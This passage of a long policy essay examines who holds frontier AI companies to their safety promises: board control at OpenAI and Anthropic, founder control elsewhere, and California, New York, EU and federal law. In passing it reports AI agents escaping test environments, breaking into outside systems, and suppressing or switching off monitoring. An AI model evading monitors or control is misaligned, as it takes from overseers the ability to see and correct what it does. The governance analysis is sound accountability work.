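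Brockman wasn't writing his private journal for outsiders, so the entry is unusually good evidence of what he was thinking that day. But because people also use journals to try out thoughts they later reject, it is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders had decided.

### Altman's candour with colleagues and directors

The same lawsuit produced sworn testimony about whether Altman was honest with the people around him. A chief executive's honesty matters for verification because colleagues and directors get much of their information from the chief executive and pass it on to everyone else.

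In October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the board removed Altman, who returned five days later. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and setting his executives against one another. Sutskever testified that most of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He acknowledged that some of it was second-hand, and said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

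The former OpenAI director Helen Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a specific case reported by the journalist Keach Hagey in 2025, Altman said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip review by the joint safety board OpenAI ran with Microsoft. According to Hagey, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who had not said this.

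Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. In March 2024 he apologised for how he had dealt with a director he thought was harming OpenAI, saying he should have shown more grace and care. A law firm's review that month found that the board had lost trust in him, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

Several senior people who worked closely with Altman made similar complaints, which should carry some weight as evidence. But the complaints are less independent than they look. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, the directors relied on Sutskever's memo, and Hagey's story also depends on what Murati found. Some of the accusers had also tried to remove Altman, so they have reputations to defend. The GPT-4 Turbo accusation is the most useful because it concerns a specific statement about a specific safety check, which the lawyer could confirm or deny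 under oath. The verdict in Musk's case doesn't settle whether the accusations are true, since the jury was deciding Musk's claims and not whether the memo was accurate.

Outsiders have also questioned Altman's statements. In 2024, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to him about a "discrepancy" between his public comments and OpenAI's reported actions on whistleblowing.

### Companies where nobody speaks

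Almost all of this evidence concerns OpenAI. That may be because OpenAI is worse than its competitors, but it also has the best-known product, a co-founder rich enough to sue it for years, and many former employees whom it released from their promises of silence. Korbak and colleagues say that, until their own dismissal, staff could disagree openly. A company like that will produce more public dissent than one where people never start arguing.

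Employees elsewhere do speak about the technology in general. NPR reports that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, and that the Hugging Face breach contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who then issued dire warnings. Few have gone public with evidence that their own employer broke a particular promise, but that is not a good reason to rank Google, Meta or xAI above OpenAI.

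The evidence also tends to come out late. The two employees' emails became public at least two months after the breach they might have helped prevent. Sutskever's memo took about two years to become public, and Brockman's journal took eight. Such evidence may still come soon enough to decide who should answer for a broken promise, but to stop an unsafe test, a regulator has to hear from employees while the test is still running.

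## Can a company's board hold it to its promises?

An employee who warns that a test is unsafe needs to reach someone who can overrule the executives. In most companies only the board of directors can do that, because it can hire and fire the chief executive. The Accord also relies on directors, since its last layer is an independent board committee. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than most companies by writing a public mission into their founding documents and giving special bodies the power to choose directors.

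What such a board can do depends on who appoints its directors, who can remove them, what information they receive, whether they can stop a release, and who can change the rules or sue to enforce them. The power to stop a release, which gets the most attention, is of little use to directors who never hear about the danger or who would lose their seats for using it.

### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

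OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in full control. Microsoft invested about $13 billion and got no seat on that board. Investors could not remove the directors, who chose their own successors.

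On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave staff and the public almost no details. The evidence in Sutskever's memo stayed private.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever signed it too. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale might well have collapsed without Altman. He was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

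The directors kept their legal powers, and nobody had overruled them. They gave way because the nonprofit would have had little left to control if the company's employees had left for Microsoft. The employees could have carried on the same work there, under a board with no such mission.

The directors were partly to blame. If they had shown the staff specific examples of what Altman had told the board, fewer people might have signed the letter. But a safeguard has a serious weakness if it works only when part-time directors handle a corporate crisis very well.

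### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that part after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

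Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure in October 2024. A year later, she and California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time (KPBS, 2025). The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits.

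The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions OpenAI agreed with California, which largely match Delaware's. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of shares, and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule covers every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but the memorandum doesn't define what else counts as safety and security. For example, if OpenAI treated its contract with the Pentagon as an ordinary sale, its directors could consider the revenue.

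The committee can require changes to a model, or halt its release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

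Kolter's right to information depends on what management tells the company's directors, so he won't learn through this right about problems that executives don't mention to them. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard of the two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face breach, or of the earlier escapes from test environments.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, reported his testimony. In September 2026 it also assessed 20 of the conditions. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed that it was keeping eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It judged the remaining seven doubtful, partly met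 or not yet due.

| Condition | What outsiders knew in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | It still held the shares that give it this power |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The company's charter contains the rule, but there is little evidence of how directors apply it |
| The committee can halt a release | It had formally requested two delays. OpenAI had not published the dates or reasons |
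| A contract gives the committee a right of approval | OpenAI had not published the contract or confirmed that it was still in place |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | There was no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| By late October 2026, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had not named one |
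| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | The first report was due within weeks |

The overlap between the two boards is the most worrying problem. In September, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it oversees. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors OpenAI added in July, joined both boards, and the companies they run are significant OpenAI customers. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each, which might help a little, but they would still be supervising themselves.

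The conditions are much harder to change than a safety framework. The Foundation must give California Attorney General Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or the loss of its power to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. He can also take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The notice requirement doesn't give Bonta a veto, but three weeks is enough time to prepare a lawsuit, and his case over the Hugging Face breach shows he is willing to sue OpenAI.

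OpenAI could still ask for looser terms. It reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the company's structure deters investors, it may go back to the attorneys general to change the agreement, according to a critic quoted by Fortune (2026).

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have a looser duty than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing doesn't rank these, so directors could defend delaying a dangerous model or, in many cases, releasing it.

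Public benefit status mainly protects directors who want to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take that concern into account. But experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

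Delaware law lets shareholders sue over how directors strike this balance. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. $2 million would buy about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the $88.91 closing price on 20 November 2026, the day the company completed its share sale, so a fairly small fund could bring a case. The fund would probably struggle to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve. People who own no shares can't sue on this ground.

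Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that its mission would not depend only on directors' goodwill. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that has no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors under the final share-offering document. One of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three entirely on its own, which is less than a majority.

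The trust's majority has also been fragile. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates it to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May, and the trust had not filled it by 7 October. That left three directors on each side, and loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could break a tie. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not outvote Dario Amodei and the others if the board split along those lines. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during this period.

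The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. This protects them from investors, but no outside group can replace them if they do the job badly. The four serving in November came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. All are distinguished, but none is known for work in AI safety. Based on the filing, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

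The trustees influence Anthropic through the directors they choose and the advice they give, but the trust can't order the company to do anything. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, citing the filing, that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Under the charter in force before the share sale, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

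### What the share sale changed

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, a company owned by its seven co-founders received a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, no matter how many shares Anthropic sells. The founders therefore decide who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

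If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, it follows the public's vote. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Anthropic would then divide its directors into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Few large American companies still do this because it slows down shareholders who want to replace a board, which is presumably why Anthropic would do it.

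The trust's power to pick most directors makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. The trustees are supposed to be independent of management, but they must tell the committee, and therefore Amodei, whom they plan to appoint as a new trustee. They don't need the committee's consent.

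It is harder to establish whether shareholders can get rid of the trust. In June 2026, Fortune described a paper comparing the two companies' structures, which warned that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could use a "kill switch" on the trust. But the company charter contained no such mechanism that autumn, and loops found that it allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. The mechanism was therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

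The share sale seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can now overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, whose special shares let them vote only on limited matters. The employees' vote could be a safeguard, since many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive against the board, even though they had no formal vote. At Anthropic, a founder in a dispute with the trust could apparently ask employees to settle it by voting.

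### Companies that their founders control

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026. Each man can therefore choose the board that supervises him. Both companies signed the Accord and are due to have an independent board committee review their compliance, but the founder could replace any committee member who tried to block a release.

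xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It dropped that status by May 2024, but the press didn't notice until August 2025. Public benefit status is a weak commitment when one person has enough votes to remove it.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. The division has no outside shareholders of its own and no separate board with power over its parent. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, but they report to managers who are also responsible for Google's profits.

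Investors have largely accepted founder control. According to data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter and cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. A founder with this much power can also choose caution without asking investors, so whether the company is cautious depends on what the founder wants.

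| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta; xAI within SpaceX | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseers? | The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and its own successors | The trust elects four directors and the founders' share decides the other three. Trustees appoint trustees | The founder, through his votes | Google's management. Page and Brin's votes weigh heavily in electing Alphabet's board |
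| Who can remove them? | The nonprofit's board | The trust can remove its own directors. Founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust | The founder | Google's management, or Alphabet's shareholders for its board |
| What information do they receive? | Kolter gets what the company's directors get, and his committee can ask for more | Directors rely mainly on management. The trust has had notice of some major actions | Mainly what management reports | Mainly what management reports |
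| Can they stop a release? | Yes, the Safety and Security Committee can | Yes, by a majority of the board | Formally yes, but the founder can replace them | Google's management and Alphabet's board can |
| Who can change the rules or enforce them? | The nonprofit must approve major changes. Attorneys general get notice and can sue | Founders and employees for the trust. Shareholders with enough stock can sue over the balance of interests | The founder can change most rules. Shareholders have ordinary rights to sue | Alphabet can change them. Shareholders have ordinary rights to sue |

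### A worked example: the safety staff want to stop a release

Suppose a new model gets out of its test environment in 3 of 200 trials. The safety team wants six weeks to find out why. The chief executive thinks the monitoring is good enough and wants to release the model on Thursday.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the safeguards and make a recommendation. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he names then decides, so he could approve the release. The Safety and Security Committee could still halt it, even if the model was within OpenAI's thresholds, and could consider only the mission in doing so.

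But the committee has to find out about the three escapes by Thursday. Kolter would hear about them if executives had told the company's directors. If executives had reported only that the model passed its safety review, he would need to know what to ask. His committee is made up of part-time directors and appears to have no staff of its own. An employee could write to it directly, but might fear for their career after the dismissals in October. Outside evaluators could also tell the committee, since Transluce will send it the full report, but a pilot covering a handful of models might not include this one.

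If the committee halted the release and Altman refused to comply, the nonprofit could remove the company's directors and appoint new ones who would replace him. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be removing themselves. The attorneys general could also go to court, but probably not in time to stop the release.

Anthropic's 2025 policy left such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. The board can overrule them, as any company's board can. If all seven seats are full and the directors divide according to who chose them, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three and stop the release, but it goes ahead if one of the four sides with Amodei. With one trust seat vacant, as in early October, the same division produces a three-three tie, which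 Amodei could break in his own favour under the charter at that time unless he had a conflict of interest.

Anthropic's directors would have some help from the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and both hold trust seats. At least 200 employees also see the company's unredacted risk reports, which makes it hard to hide a known problem within the company. The trustees couldn't stop the release themselves. Once the model was out, they could remove a director who had voted for it, and that prospect might influence the vote.

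Outsiders would probably never hear about the disagreement at either company. They know about the OpenAI committee's two formal delays only because a billionaire's lawsuit against the company went to trial. METR's team at Anthropic might learn of such a dispute and could report it, though Anthropic can ask for some redactions. Customers may notice a halt because an expected model is late, but when a chief executive overrules the safety staff and the board agrees, the model comes out on time and the public has no reason to ask questions.

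### Do mission-bound boards restrain anyone?

Kolter's testimony is the most direct evidence that boards do hold companies to their promises. He said under oath that the committee had twice used its formal power to impose delays. But he chairs the committee, and he testified while OpenAI was defending itself in court. Without dates or reasons, nobody can tell whether the delays prevented something dangerous or just gave staff more time to finish paperwork. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

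OpenAI's first restructuring plan is stronger evidence. The company had rewritten its safety framework without asking anyone, but when it tried to end the nonprofit's oversight, it could not, because two public officials had the legal standing to object. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman was surely an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his point.

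The first reason to doubt that the board can hold Anthropic to its promises is financial. Anthropic's largest outside shareholders have little formal influence, because the shares Amazon and Google held after the share sale (14.6% and 13.4% of the company) carry no general vote. But Zinner also reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Several suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Even if the directors can ignore shareholders, the company still has to meet these commitments, and a long halt would cut the revenue it uses to pay them.

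Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, which is more than a year's spending commitments. A board that thought a six-month pause was necessary could therefore probably afford one in 2027. If spending grows as planned, it might not be able to in 2030.

Staff can defeat a board more quickly than investors can, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Employees usually own shares and like their colleagues, and they often admire the founders who hired them. They can also be a board's best allies, because they know first when something is wrong. Whether they support the board may depend on whether it can show them its reasons. A dispute over three escapes in 200 trials would be much easier to explain to engineers than a general complaint about candour.

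A board's dependence on management is a more ordinary problem, and I think a more important one to fix, because it can weaken oversight without any open conflict. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, so his answer is less damning than it sounds. But if the chair sees the nonprofit mainly as a grantmaker, the nonprofit is unlikely to hire the engineers it would need to check what the company tells it.

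A board can also be faithful to its mission and still let the company abandon a promise. Anthropic's board approved the policy that dropped the promise to pause, after the company consulted the trust. The directors may have sincerely accepted the company's argument about careless rivals, and a mission as broad as humanity's long-term benefit allows that argument. A narrow rule that directors could not reinterpret, even a crude one, would have better protected anyone who relied on the promise.

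The easiest improvements concern information. OpenAI could give its committee a few technical staff who report to Kolter and whose pay and promotion the company doesn't control. Anthropic could fill the trust's seats promptly and publish the full terms on which anyone can overrule the trust. Both companies could require that any written objection from safety staff reach the relevant directors unedited, within a day and before the release. They could also publish each year how many objections the directors received and how often they agreed with the staff.

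## What can the law enforce, and against whom?

Two attorneys general could stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's oversight because the law gave them a right to object. No official has comparable power to enforce most safety promises. If a company promises a president that it will run a test and then skips it, nobody can sue over the broken promise alone.

Legislators can turn such a promise into a duty by requiring companies to write safety rules and penalising them for breaking those rules. They can also penalise false statements about safety, including voluntary ones. California and New York mainly hold companies to their own rules and statements, while the European Union sets more of the rules itself.

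### Making companies follow their own rules

California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights, outside assessment and risks from models used only internally. If the developer breaks its framework, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore binds a company to a framework it could once ignore without legal penalty, at least until the company changes it.

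SB 53 sets few standards for how good the framework must be. A company has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. It may also weaken the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause without breaking SB 53, even if the promise had been in the separate framework it wrote for the law.

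Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't request these summaries, or the reports that companies file after serious incidents. From January 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual overview of the incidents. The law's requirements don't apply where they strictly conflict with a developer's federal contract, so a military contract could override some of them.

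*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. These are reasonable arguments for letting companies propose their own precautions first, but the law's provisions for checking them are weak. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis.

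New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost more through amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original would have required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains neither provision.

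The amended act is still stricter than California's in some ways. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. To operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, can write further rules and add reporting duties without waiting for the legislature. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

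### Europe's heavier penalties

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and regulators can add models trained with less compute case by case (Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act itself imposes these duties, so a developer can't remove them by changing its own policy.

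The Act is vague about how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing it is voluntary. Meta refused that month, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act by other means. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

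The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company that refuses access. California's attorney general can subpoena documents, but SB 53 gives nobody a comparable power to examine a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
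| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations, or picked by regulators |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and file a disclosure statement | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
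| Outside evaluation | Not required | Not required | Normally required under the Code |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general seeks penalties and the Department of Financial Services supervises | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
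| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. Early in 2026, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it $600 million. California legislators had earlier cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but even the original maximum would have been less than five hours' revenue.

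SB 53's fines could still add up if a court counted many violations. If a company were found to have broken the law, the loss of customers and government contracts might also hurt it more than the fine. But a $1 million fine would give a company little reason to delay a valuable model by a month.

### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

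OpenAI's claim that its wording was ambiguous may help it less in court than in a press statement. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A judge would still have to decide what the framework required, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. If he declines, a court may never rule on the question.

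The Hugging Face breach exposes a different weakness in SB 53: OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report the breach to the state, even though most people would call it a serious incident. Under the law, a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets a very high threshold for such a risk. Deception of the developer counts only if a model uses it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

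A later discovery fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this by deceiving the company, OpenAI may have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did so, because these reports are confidential.

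### When a false promise is itself illegal

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on much older law. The state's Attorney General cites its unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found.

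The older laws have some advantages over SB 53. They don't require a catastrophe, and they let a court order a company to change its conduct. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a misleading claim that reaches many people can count as many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial court had counted individual misleading communications as violations. OpenAI's claims about how it tested its models also reached many people, but the state would have to persuade a judge to count violations in a similar way.

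Deception law works best on definite statements, because a court can disprove "we monitor every test" far more easily than "safety is core to our mission." The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, or to say less. SB 53 partly counters this by making publication compulsory.

American securities law also protects investors by forbidding false statements that would matter to someone buying or selling shares, and statements about safety can qualify. In 2018, after a 737 MAX crashed, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later accused Boeing of making such assurances while knowing of a problem with the flight-control system. Boeing settled for $200 million in 2022, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million himself. Neither admitted wrongdoing.

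A closer precedent for AI is the SEC's 2023 suit against the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, which was based partly on a statement on the company's website describing its security practices. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the fraud claim over the website statement proceed, and the SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025. A public claim about security can therefore be the basis of a fraud suit against a named executive, but only if someone is willing to pursue it.

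These rules became more important when Anthropic sold shares to the public. If its registration statement contained a material falsehood about safety, investors who lost money could sue the company without proving intent. They could also sue the directors and the executives who signed the statement, who would be liable unless they showed that they had investigated with reasonable care. But securities law compensates people for losses on their shares, so someone whose hospital lost its records to an escaped AI agent would need a different law.

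### A federal test that the public can't read

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to be tested or audited. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. The order calls for classified tests for dangerous hacking ability and expressly rules out any compulsory licence (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May because he thought it might slow American companies down.

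The government gets up to 30 days with a model before its release, according to Newsday (2026), and the director of the National Security Agency leads the decision on which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order as a step forward but warned that so much discretion could let officials use the process against a company they were in a dispute with, such as Anthropic.

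In September, 28 organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the detailed testing framework, which remains confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accept that the government may need to keep parts secret, but argue that the standards and procedures should be public because the government is gaining power over who may use these models and Congress can't build on a framework it hasn't read. They also complain that sharing the document only with the largest developers puts smaller ones at a disadvantage.

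This seems right for most of the framework. Publishing the test questions could help a hostile state or let a developer train its model to pass, but disclosing what happens when a model fails would do neither. At present a company could announce that it had completed federal testing, and the public would not know whether that required passing.

Several bills would go further. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), warns that evaluators alone can't change a company's behaviour. She wants developers to have a duty to fix what the evaluators find, and responsibilities to be clearly assigned. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act,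 a 2025 Senate bill, would require testing by the Department of Energy and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without it.

Congress could also weaken enforcement. The White House has asked it to override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that the administration's March 2026 recommendations included no federal duty to publish a safety framework or have it verified. If Congress agreed, SB 53 and RAISE could lose force with no federal equivalent to replace them.

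### Why a fine may miss the people who decided

SB 53, RAISE and the AI Act's rules for these models all rely on entity liability, so the company pays the penalty. This makes sense because the company has more money than its executives and profited from the decision, and a prosecutor doesn't have to work out which individuals were responsible. The company can also discipline its own staff afterwards.

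But by the time the company pays the fine, the executive who rushed a test may have left, perhaps with a bonus for releasing the model on time. Shareholders bear the fine, though most had no say in the decision. A founder with a large stake bears part of it, but SB 53's maximum fine would be a tiny fraction of the wealth of Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

Punishing individuals instead runs into what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he pointed out that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they had a valid excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they could not have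 controlled, and blaming the whole group, because that treats the official who objected like the one who gave the order.

The Hugging Face breach shows why it is difficult to hold any one person responsible. Different people at OpenAI built the test environment, chose to test models without the usual safeguards, and set the release schedule, while executives replied to employees' warnings. Each could truthfully say that the breach would not have happened without somebody else's mistake. Sam Altman was reportedly distant from day-to-day security decisions, which might excuse him or might be the very thing he should answer for.

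Investigators can try to work this out afterwards, or a law can settle part of it beforehand by naming who must answer for each task. Governments have tried such laws for company accounts and banks.

### Executives who sign for the accounts

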